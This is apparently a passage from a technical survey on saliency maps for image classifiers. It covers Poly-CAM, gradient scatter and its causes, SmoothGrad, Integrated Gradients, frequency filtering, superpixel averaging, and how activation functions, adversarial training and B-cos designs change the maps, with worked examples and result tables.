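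Before each multiplication, the method divides every value in the finer map by the average of its block. Suppose two coarse cells have the values 8 and 2, and the finer map has the values 1, 3, 6, 2. Its two blocks average 2 and 4, so division gives 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5. If each coarse value is copied across its block, the product is 4, 12, 3, 1. The blocks still average 8 and 2, so the coarse map determines how much saliency each area gets and the finer map only distributes it within that area. Without the division, the product would be 8, 24, 12, 4, and the second area would gain relative importance just because its early activations are strong. When Englebert and colleagues left out the division, the maps shrank to a few high-contrast features such as eyes and beaks, and one also highlighted a diver next to a shark.

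Poly-CAM has three versions. One uses Score-CAM's weights, another uses the fall in probability when each channel's area is hidden, and the third combines the two. Hiding areas gives more weight to context. In an image of a crane, it emphasised the hook, while revealing areas, as Score-CAM does, emphasised the mast and jib. The combined version needs two masked images per channel, or 2,944 runs of the network for five layers of VGG16.

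These are the combined insertion and deletion scores from the same experiment:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Score-CAM | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| LayerCAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM, combined version | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| RISE | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The first three methods differ only in their channel weights, and their scores are nearly equal. Methods that produce finer maps score somewhat higher, but the finest detail adds little. On VGG16, Poly-CAM's score rose from 0.42 to 0.45 when its grid grew from 14×14 to 28×28, and the remaining three doublings added 0.01 in total. On ResNet50, the last doubling added nothing, and RISE's maps of soft blobs scored as well as Poly-CAM's. Noise also hardly lowers the score, since Zoom-CAM equalled Poly-CAM on VGG16 despite its noisier maps.

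Fine detail can still help a person looking for a small structure. Englebert and colleagues show an X-ray in which a class activation map covered a large area around a fracture, while Poly-CAM marked the broken bone edges and a loose fragment. But dividing by block averages gives each highlighted area the pattern of the early channels, which respond to edges and textures in any object. The general location of a highlight in a Poly-CAM map is therefore better evidence about the class than its exact outline.

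## Differentiating with respect to pixels: why gradient maps scatter and how they are smoothed

The gradient map has the simplest definition of any saliency map. For an image x with class score S(x), Simonyan and colleagues based the value of pixel i on the derivative

Mᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all the pixels. In a timing test by Muzellec and colleagues, gradient maps for 100 images took 0.78 seconds, while RISE maps took 626 seconds.

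A gradient map usually looks like a cloud of specks, densest around the object. Part of the scatter comes from how the map is defined, and the rest from the layers the gradient passes through on its way back to the pixels.

### One derivative per pixel

Each derivative assumes that all the other pixels stay the same. Suppose a very small network compares neighbouring pixels:

S = 5(x₁ − x₂) + 5(x₃ − x₄)

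Its derivatives are 5, −5, 5, −5. The sign changes from each value to the next, yet the values describe the formula exactly. Convolutional networks contain many filters of this kind, because a filter detects an edge by comparing neighbouring pixels. Scatter alone therefore does not prove that something has gone wrong.

Brightening all four pixels by the same amount wouldn't change the score. A method with a larger unit would give the four pixels a single value, but the gradient calculation has no step that makes the values of neighbouring pixels similar. The map is smooth only if the network responds similarly to neighbouring pixels.

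### Max-pooling

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by dividing it into small windows, often 2×2, and keeping only the largest value in each. Take the row 5, 3, 2, 7 and pool it in pairs. The outputs are 5 and 7. Let a and b be the derivatives of the score with respect to these two outputs. A slight change to the 3 or the 2 affects neither output, so both have a derivative of zero. Average pooling, by contrast, uses every input equally:

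| Pooling | Derivatives of the four inputs |
|---|---|
| Max | a, 0, 0, b |
| Average | a/2, a/2, b/2, b/2 |

Both rows add up to a + b. If a and b are both 1, the first row has a total variation of 2 and the second has none.

A 2×2 max-pooling window passes the derivative to one of its four inputs. VGG16 has five max-pooling layers, so with nothing between them, only one pixel in 1,024 would have a nonzero derivative. The convolutions between these layers spread each nonzero value over its neighbours, so real maps have few exact zeros, but the spreading starts from isolated points.

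A tiny difference can also decide which input in a max-pooling window receives the derivative. If the two largest inputs are 0.50 and 0.49, the first receives all of it. Raising the second by 0.02 moves the whole derivative to the second, although the pooled output only rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

Muzellec and colleagues tested the effect of pooling by following the gradient backwards through a ResNet50. At each layer they measured the slope of the gradient's Fourier signature, which is close to zero when a map has a lot of fine variation. The slope jumped at each max-pooling layer between the network's blocks and stayed fairly stable inside the blocks. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar profile, so the jumps come from the network's architecture rather than its training.

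A version of the network with average pooling had much steeper slopes, and therefore smoother gradients. But this version also used average pooling in place of the strided convolutions, which skip positions as they move across the image, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to max-pooling. The same experiment on VGG16 isolates the effect better, because max-pooling is the only operation that shrinks its feature maps. In VGG16, max-pooling left more high-frequency power in the gradient than the convolutions did, while average pooling left less. The trained VGG16's convolutions even smoothed the gradient somewhat within each block, until the next pooling layer roughened it again.

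### Strides and checkerboards

A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time. Suppose the filter is three pixels wide and all its weights are 1. The windows then cover pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on. Pixel 3 belongs to two windows, while pixels 2 and 4 belong to one each. If the score is the sum of the outputs, the derivatives away from the ends alternate:

1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2

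With a stride of 1, every pixel would belong to three windows and have a derivative of 3. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the uneven overlap that larger strides can cause in networks that generate images. These networks enlarge feature maps with the same operation that carries a gradient back through a strided convolution.

The pattern can appear even without overlap. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. Each pixel falls in exactly one window, so its derivative is the weight applied to it, and the map repeats a 2×2 tile of three 1s and one −1. Because the operation is linear, the same pattern appears for every image.

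One of their remedies changes only the backward pass. It makes four copies of the gradient, shifts them by 0 or 1 pixels down and across, and averages them. In the example, every pixel then equals (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or 0.5, and the checkerboard disappears. In four real networks, this reduced the total variation of gradient maps by 19.5% on average.

Herdt and colleagues measured that reduction in hidden layers rather than at the pixels. In their ResNet34 examples, the hidden layers had strong checkerboards but the maps at the input were smooth. They used DeepLIFT rather than the plain gradient, but the examples suggest that regular grids explain only part of the scatter in pixel maps.

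Large strides can make a gradient map look blocky. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 first cuts the image into separate 16×16-pixel patches and converts each into a list of numbers. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) found that its gradient maps had a visible patch structure, which the maps of two ResNets lacked. They differentiated a measure of a training image's influence on another prediction, rather than a class score, but the gradient passes back through the patches in the same way.

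Bacha and George add that the values often look uniform within a patch. The design doesn't require this, since each pixel in a patch has its own weights. But pixels on either side of a patch border get their derivatives from different lists of numbers, which can make the border visible.

### Derivatives that change from one image to the next

Most of these classifiers use ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input becomes positive. With many ReLUs, the score is made up of linear pieces, and the pixel derivatives can jump wherever two pieces meet.

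Smilkov and colleagues showed how sharp these changes can be. They moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see, and tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

Differentiation exaggerates small ripples in the score. Suppose the score depends on the value t of one pixel as

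sin t + 0.1 sin 50t

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.1, one-tenth as much as the main trend. The derivative is

cos t + 5 cos 50t

Here the ripple is five times as large as the trend. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove that, in general, differentiation amplifies the high-frequency parts of a classifier's response and averaging over random changes to the input damps them.

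They stress that "frequency" here means how quickly the score oscillates as a single pixel's value changes. It isn't spatial frequency, so the theorem doesn't directly predict specks. Specks probably appear because each pixel is at a different point on its own ripple. In the example, one pixel could have a derivative near 6 and its neighbour one near −4, even if both follow the same trend.

Depth makes the derivatives less stable. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) analysed untrained ReLU networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Under its assumptions, the correlation between the gradients for two different inputs halves with every layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.001. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which ResNets use to carry signals past some layers. This loss of correlation is a plausible cause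 of scatter in trained classifiers, but the analysis covers only untrained networks, so it doesn't show how much of the scatter the loss explains.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose in *Why Are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that gradient maps also scatter because irrelevant features pass through ReLUs. A unit that responds to the background with an activation of 0.01 has the same ReLU derivative, 1, as a unit that responds to the object with an activation of 5, so the backward pass lets the gradient through both. They block the gradient wherever its product with the activation is below a threshold. If both units receive a gradient of 0.2, the products are 0.002 and 1, and a threshold between the two blocks only the background unit's gradient.

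### Why guided backpropagation draws outlines

Guided backpropagation also changes what happens at each ReLU. The ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient where the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it where the gradient itself is negative:

| ReLU input | Incoming gradient | Ordinary backpropagation | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
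| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A pixel affects the score along many paths through the network, and its derivative is the sum of their contributions. Suppose the positive and negative contributions to one pixel add up to 5 and −4.8, and those to its neighbour add up to 4.9 and −5.2. The ordinary derivatives are then 0.2 and −0.3. They have opposite signs, even though the two pixels have almost the same connections to the score, because each derivative is a small difference between large numbers. If guided backpropagation removes the negative contributions, the values become 5 and 4.9.

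Without this near-cancellation, neighbouring pixels along an edge can have similar values. The remaining signal reaches the pixels through early filters that were active for the image, many of which detect edges, so the map looks like a line drawing of the photograph. It is also more stable. When Muzellec and colleagues added noise to the image, guided backpropagation maps changed by 0.28 on their scale and plain gradient maps by 0.67.

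However, the result is no longer the derivative of the score. The sharp outlines also give little information about the class. In the Grad-CAM experiments, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps in their comparison but often failed on photographs with a uniform background. It also seemed the worst at separating two objects in the same picture.

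### SmoothGrad

If the derivatives fluctuate between images that look identical, their average over many such images should be more informative than a single value. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. Bacha and George still used 10% noise and 50 copies in most of their 2025 examples. In Muzellec and colleagues' timing test, SmoothGrad took 46.6 seconds for 100 images, about 60 times as long as the plain gradient.

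SmoothGrad averages each pixel's derivative over noisy copies of the image. It does not average neighbouring pixels, as blurring would, but it can still make their derivatives more alike. In the max-pooling example, with pixels of 0.50 and 0.49 and a σ of 0.1, the first pixel is larger in about 53% of the noisy copies. The average derivatives are then about 0.53a and 0.47a, instead of a and 0. If the pixels were 0.9 and 0.1, the first would be larger in almost every copy, and the average derivatives would stay close to a and 0.

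The amount of noise determines which fluctuations disappear. For the score with a ripple, these are the sizes of the two parts of the derivative:

| σ | Main trend | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 4.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Too little noise leaves the ripple dominant, and too much weakens the trend as well. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the combination of differentiation and noise as a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. For SquareGrad, a version that averages the squares of the derivatives, they derive the weight of frequency ω:

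ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

Doubling σ halves the frequency at which this weight is highest. Maps made with different noise levels therefore show different parts of the classifier's response, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that these maps can contradict one another. They warn against choosing the σ whose map looks right, since this can favour what the viewer already expected.

Squaring also changes which pixels count as important. If a pixel's derivatives are 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and SquareGrad gives it 9. A value of 0 is appropriate for a pixel with no consistent direction of influence, while 9 is appropriate for one that strongly affects the score in a direction that depends on the context.

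SmoothGrad cannot remove a pattern that stays in the same place in every noisy copy. In the 2×2 stride example, the derivatives don't depend on the image, so their average over noisy copies is the same checkerboard. This may be one reason SmoothGrad maps often keep a fine texture even with many copies.

### Integrated Gradients and its paths

Integrated Gradients also averages derivatives, but it was a response to saturation rather than to scatter. Suppose the score rises at a rate of 2 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. If the pixel's value is 1, its derivative is zero even though its brightness produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and averages the derivatives on a straight path to the real image:

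IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the derivative is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 1, and so is the pixel's value in the map. The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

The maps stay grainy partly because all the pixels change together along the path. If the baseline is black, halving the brightness turns pixels of 0.50 and 0.49 into 0.25 and 0.245, and the first stays larger all along the path. If the network max-pools these pixels directly, the first receives the whole derivative every time, and the second receives none, even after averaging. SmoothGrad avoids this by changing each pixel independently.

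Integrated Gradients then multiplies the average derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which adds texture from the photograph. The stability test by Muzellec and colleagues fits this explanation. When they added noise to the image, Integrated Gradients maps changed by 0.72, slightly more than plain gradient maps (0.67) and much more than SmoothGrad maps (0.22).

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) developed *Guided Integrated Gradients* to reduce the noise that irrelevant pixels pick up along the path. Consider a score that depends on two pixels, x and y:

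S = x + 4x(1 − x)y

Both pixels are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Changing y has no effect in the image, where 1 − x is zero, or in the baseline, where x is zero. But halfway along the straight path between them, where x is 0.5, the derivative with respect to y is 1. Integrated Gradients gives y a value of 0.67 and x only 0.33.

Guided Integrated Gradients uses a different path. At each step it moves only the pixels whose derivatives are closest to zero and leaves the others for later. In the example, y goes from 0 to 1 while x is still 0, so y gets a value of 0. Then x moves and gets the full value of 1. The values still add up to the change in the score, but the irrelevant pixel no longer appears on the map. This removes some of the specks, but it doesn't tie neighbouring pixels together, so the remaining high values can still be far apart.

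### Filtering out the fine detail

Muzellec and colleagues smooth the gradient across the image directly. Their method, FORGrad, applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, removes frequencies above a cut-off σ, and reverses the transform. For example, removing the highest frequency from the scattered row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves 0.5 everywhere.

The cut-off determines how the map looks. In an example that multiplies the gradient by the image, a cut-off of 220 left a noisy pattern. At 80 the map had larger, clearer patches, at 10 it emphasised the main features of the object, and at 5 it was too diffuse to be useful. The best value varied by network and method.

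For an image 224 pixels wide, a cut-off of 224 means no filtering. The finest pattern such an image can hold has 112 cycles, so the cut-off σ is probably the full width of the band that the filter keeps, counting positive and negative frequencies separately. If so, a cut-off of 10 keeps waves of up to 5 cycles per image, in which each bright or dark stripe is at least 22 pixels wide. Fewer than about 120 independent numbers are enough to describe such a map, so its effective resolution is closer to that of a Grad-CAM map than to that of the original 50,176 derivatives.

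Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest combined insertion and deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet images, then tested it on 1,280 others. These are the results for ResNet50, where higher is better:

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times image | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
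| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

SmoothGrad gained the most from filtering, so averaging over noisy copies must have left a lot of fine variation for the filter to remove. Filtered SmoothGrad came close to RISE's score of 0.41 and took less than a tenth of the time.

SquareGrad and VarGrad didn't improve, although Muzellec and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. VarGrad uses the variance of the derivatives over the noisy copies. Both methods discard the sign of the derivatives, which may already remove much of the fine variation, as taking absolute values does.

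The gains don't seem to come from a test that gives smooth maps higher scores. In a control experiment, random soft blobs scored −0.018, and the same pixels in random positions scored slightly higher, at 0.041. A second measure, μFidelity, compares the saliency of random sets of pixels with the fall in the model's score when researchers remove those pixels. It hardly changed after filtering, but it gives higher scores to maps with fine detail even when they are meaningless, since the random blobs scored 0.14 and the rearranged pixels 0.31.

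Filtering the gradient before the rest of a method's calculation also worked better than filtering the finished map. The benefit was smaller for a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling layers.

### Averaging over superpixels

Averaging a gradient map within superpixels turns it into flat regions with hard edges. The derivatives still come from the same backward pass, but the map now looks much more like a LIME map than a plain gradient map. Whether a map looks blocky therefore depends on the unit of the finished map, such as a pixel or a superpixel, rather than on the family of method that produced it.

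SWAG, from Hartley and colleagues, divides the photograph into about 300 superpixels with SLIC. It computes a guided backpropagation map, takes the largest magnitude among each pixel's three colour channels, and gives every superpixel the average of its pixels. To check whether the gradients mattered, they kept the superpixels and replaced the values inside them. These are the results of the deletion test on ImageNet photographs, with black replacing the deleted pixels (lower is better):

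| Values averaged in each superpixel | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Plain gradient | 0.134 | 0.190 |
| Edges found by a simple filter | 0.154 | 0.188 |
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.210 |

All four versions, including the one made from random noise, have the same possible outlines. On ResNet50, averaging the plain gradient worked no better than averaging edges unrelated to the classifier. Guided backpropagation did much better, but its map without superpixels scored 0.051 on VGG16 and 0.074 on ResNet50, so averaging made the order of the pixels less precise on this test.

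Hartley and colleagues got a different result when they removed the most salient pixels from a dataset of bird photographs and retrained a ResNet50 on what was left. Removing SWAG's regions reduced the retrained networks' accuracy more than removing the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation. One explanation is that removing a few precise pixels leaves similar evidence in neighbouring pixels, which a retrained network can learn to use.

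XRAI uses Integrated Gradients to weight its regions. According to Hartley and colleagues, it combines several overlapping sets of superpixels and widens each region by 5 pixels. Strong derivatives often lie along edges, where superpixel algorithms also put their borders, so without the widening, the evidence from one edge can be split between two regions. XRAI took about 31 seconds per image on VGG16, while SWAG took 0.12 seconds.

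Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, average signed derivatives instead of magnitudes. For a superpixel S with |S| pixels, each pixel receives

(1/|S|) Σ ∂f/∂xⱼ

where f is the class probability and the sum runs over the pixels j in S. This shows how the probability responds when all the pixels in the superpixel brighten together. If the derivatives are 5, −5, 5 and −5, the signed average is 0, while an average of magnitudes would be 5. The two kinds of map can therefore disagree completely about a finely textured area, even with the same superpixels and the same gradient.

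Gong and colleagues average maps over superpixels to make maps from separately trained networks more alike. Averaging 40 pixels reduces their random errors by a factor of about 6 if the errors are independent. They prove that averaging a trained network's map and an ideal network's map over the same superpixels can't increase the difference between them. This guarantee is limited, because it also holds when the whole image is one superpixel. In their experiments, very large superpixels made the maps both less similar and less faithful. They recommend dividing an ImageNet photograph into 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels, or roughly 25 to 50 pixels each in a 224 by 224 image.

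The shape of the groups also mattered. Gong and colleagues compared superpixels with squares and with random sets of pixels, using the same number of groups. These are the scores for the plain gradient on 200 ImageNet photographs, as percentages:

| Grouping | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 54.2 | 14.0 |
| Superpixels | 62.9 | 13.8 |
| Squares | 58.0 | 21.4 |
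| Random sets | 42.9 | 23.0 |

Averaging helps when the pixels in a group play a similar role, which randomly grouped pixels do not. With Integrated Gradients, however, superpixels raised the insertion score from 60.5 to 64.4 but worsened the deletion score from 11.3 to 13.4. A few precise pixels may be enough to lower the class probability, but restoring it takes whole parts of an object.

As in LIME, the borders of these regions come from the photograph's colours. Hartley and colleagues therefore tried running SLIC on the guided backpropagation map instead, so that it grouped neighbouring pixels with similar gradient values. This lowered SWAG's deletion result from 0.092 to 0.073 on VGG16 and from 0.119 to 0.095 on ResNet50. The new borders depend on the classifier only indirectly, because guided backpropagation tends to reproduce the photograph's outlines.

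## How the classifier's design and training change its maps

Noise averaging, frequency filtering and superpixels all smooth a gradient map while leaving the classifier as it is. Changing the classifier, the only learned part of the method, can alter the map just as much.

### Smoother activation functions

Because a ReLU's derivative jumps at zero, inputs of 0.01 and −0.01 at neighbouring locations get opposite treatment, even though they are nearly identical. The softplus function replaces the ReLU's sharp corner with a curve:

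softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

β sets how sharply the curve bends, and a very large β makes it nearly identical to an ordinary ReLU. With β = 0.9, the derivative is 0.502 at 0.01 and 0.498 at −0.01, so about half the gradient passes through at both inputs.

Mehrpanah and colleagues, who introduced Expected Frequency (EF), trained networks that differed only in β. They expected the smoother networks' maps to show less fine variation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but their derivatives can differ greatly if the network's response changes abruptly between those values. The researchers' proof of the link between smoothness and fine variation treats networks as kernel methods, a simpler family of models, so the experiments are an important check.

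They used plain convolutional networks and three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, at two image sizes). They repeated the training with 10 random seeds per dataset. Softplus networks learn more slowly, so they stopped every network at the same validation accuracy: 80% for Fashion-MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for Imagenette. On average, EF rose with β on every dataset. These are the Imagenette results, multiplied by 10,000:

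| Method | ReLU | Softplus, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.202 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 |

Replacing ReLU with softplus lowered the plain gradient's EF more than SmoothGrad did, and SmoothGrad could then lower it only a little further. In the softplus network, guided backpropagation has the same EF as the plain gradient, probably because it only changes the backward pass at ReLUs, and this network has none.

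The accuracy limits make the comparison fair, but they also keep the classifiers weak. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limits and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks were less accurate, and the relation between β and fine variation became less clear. Replacing the ReLUs in a fully trained classifier might therefore have a smaller effect on its maps, and could reduce its accuracy.

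Mehrpanah and colleagues also varied other parts of the design. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, generally added a lot of high-frequency power to the maps. Skip connections had a slight effect and depth had little. They report that noise in the training images had a negligible effect, which is hard to reconcile with Smilkov and colleagues' visual impression. But Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't publish their results for noise, so it is hard to say which finding is more reliable.

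### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes chosen to mislead it. The usual procedure for each batch of training images is:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, with respect to the pixels.
2. Change every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit.
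4. Repeat these steps, typically 20 to 40 times.
5. Update the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max loss(x + δ, y; θ) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is an image, y is its correct class and δ is the change to the image.

A linear score shows why adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns. If two classes differ by 1 in one outline pixel and by 0.02 in each of 100 texture pixels, and every pixel has a weight of 1, the texture separates the classes by 2 and the outline by 1. The texture is therefore useful in ordinary training. But an attack that changes each pixel by 0.03 can shift the texture's contribution by 3, enough to reverse the separation it provides, while shifting the outline's contribution by only 0.03. Adversarial training therefore pushes the texture weights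 towards zero, so the 100 texture pixels disappear from the gradient map and the outline remains.

Early work found this pattern in real networks. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* measured an increase in the Gini index with adversarial training, meaning sparser maps. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared SmoothGrad maps of ResNet-18 classifiers. The maps of the adversarially trained networks were sparser and less noisy than those of ordinary networks, and they followed the contours of objects.

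They also tested the networks' reliance on texture without using saliency maps. They used style transfer to replace the textures of test images while mostly preserving the shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the ordinary network still correctly classified 7% of the images it had classified correctly before the change, compared with 15% to 21% for the adversarially trained networks. An ordinary network with deliberately reduced accuracy also scored 7%, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference. This supports the view that the contours in the maps reflect a real change in the classifier.

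### Sparser maps with smoother feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, looked more closely at what adversarial training does to gradient maps. They compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an added smoothing block. The measurements of the maps come from 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. These are the results for the plain gradient:

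| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST: Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST: output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
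| Imagenette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette: output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two datasets of small images. On Imagenette, which has the largest and most realistic photographs, the Gini index, a measure of sparsity, rose by only 0.02 and accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points. The index doesn't measure whether the remaining bright pixels form a contour or are scattered.

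Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images without changing the networks' predictions, and found that the maps from before and after were more alike for the adversarially trained networks. The smoothing block increased the similarity further.

Bhusal and colleagues measure output instability, which they call "relative output stability", by dividing the relative change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores. They report the largest result among slightly altered images with the same prediction. Higher values are worse, and adversarial training raised them on all three datasets, so the researchers conclude that it makes maps less stable in this respect.

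Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, which can rise even if the map changes no more than before. Sparse maps contain many pixels close to zero, and a pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has a relative change of 100%. Adversarial training also tends to make the scores change less, so the same change in a map is divided by a smaller number.

The smoothing block applies a 3×3 Gaussian blur to each feature map, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps:

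output = A + mix(blur(A))

The blur, which usually comes after the network's first block, also affects the gradient on its way back. With blur weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, an alternating gradient of 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes zero away from the ends, while a constant gradient stays the same. Fine alternation can therefore return only through the unblurred path, while broad patterns use both.

The block lowered output instability compared with adversarial training alone, but by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and instability remained higher than in the ordinary network on every dataset. Mean and median filters kept most of the gain in sparsity, so the Gaussian shape doesn't seem essential.

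Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10. The order was random, and the students didn't know which network a map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three maps for the same image side by side and chose the one that was easiest to understand.

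| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students often described the ordinary network's maps as "too noisy" and those of the adversarially trained networks as sharper but incomplete. Smoothing raised the information rating more than the trust rating, which was almost the same for both adversarially trained networks. The cleaner maps apparently made the students trust the adversarially trained networks' classifications much more, which is somewhat worrying because the ordinary networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate on both datasets.

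### Grids in B-cos networks

B-cos networks produce an explanation as part of the classification itself. Each unit computes

ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where x is the unit's input and ŵ is its weight vector, scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 if the input points in exactly the same direction as the weights and smaller in size otherwise. With B = 2 and an input of length 5, a perfect match gives 5, while a cosine of 0.6 gives 3 × 0.6, or 1.8. An ordinary linear unit would give 3 in the second case. Training therefore encourages weights that resemble the patterns they respond to.

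For a given image, each cosine factor is a number, so every layer acts as a matrix. Multiplying these matrices gives one weight for each input value. Each pixel's value in the saliency map is the sum, over the colour channels, of each weight times its input value, and the map's values add up to the class's output. The network receives both x and 1 − x for every colour, so a black pixel can still have a nonzero value in the map.

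These maps often contain a grid. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trace it to convolutions with a stride of 2. Such a convolution is equivalent to computing every output and then discarding every second one along each row and column. This turns the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1, or into 0, 0, 0 if the sampling starts one position later. This distortion of fine patterns into false coarse ones is called aliasing. It makes each pixel's weight depend on where it lies relative to the sampling positions, and the map displays those weights directly.

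Arya and colleagues changed the network instead of cleaning up the finished map. They computed the convolutions with a stride of 1, then shrank the grid with either BlurPool or ASAP. BlurPool blurs the values before discarding half of them in each direction, which turns the example row into 0.5 everywhere except at the ends. ASAP applies a Fourier transform and removes the frequencies that the smaller grid can't represent.

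In their example X-rays, the grid disappeared. Their numerical tests measured localisation instead of the grid itself, using the boxes around affected areas in two chest X-ray datasets. These are the averages over 15 training runs of a ResNet50 that detects pneumonia:

| Network | Accuracy | Positive saliency inside the boxes | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 80.5% | 24.1% | 4.7% |
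| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2% | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9% | 21.1% | 9.6% |

The overlap doubled, but the share of positive saliency inside the boxes fell. The reason may be that the overlap test keeps only pixels above half of the map's maximum. If a few points on a grid are extremely bright, most of the map falls below that threshold. Removing the grid can then raise the overlap without raising the share of positive saliency inside the boxes. Soft blobs also tend to score higher on this test. On the ASAP network, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 22.9%, compared with 9.6% for the built-in map. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-base, both measures improved slightly, so the effect on localisation isn't consistent.

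### The patch grid of vision transformers

A vision transformer computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each image patch. ViT-B/16 uses 16×16-pixel patches, so a 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 patch tokens. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. A token that started as a single patch can therefore depend on the whole image.

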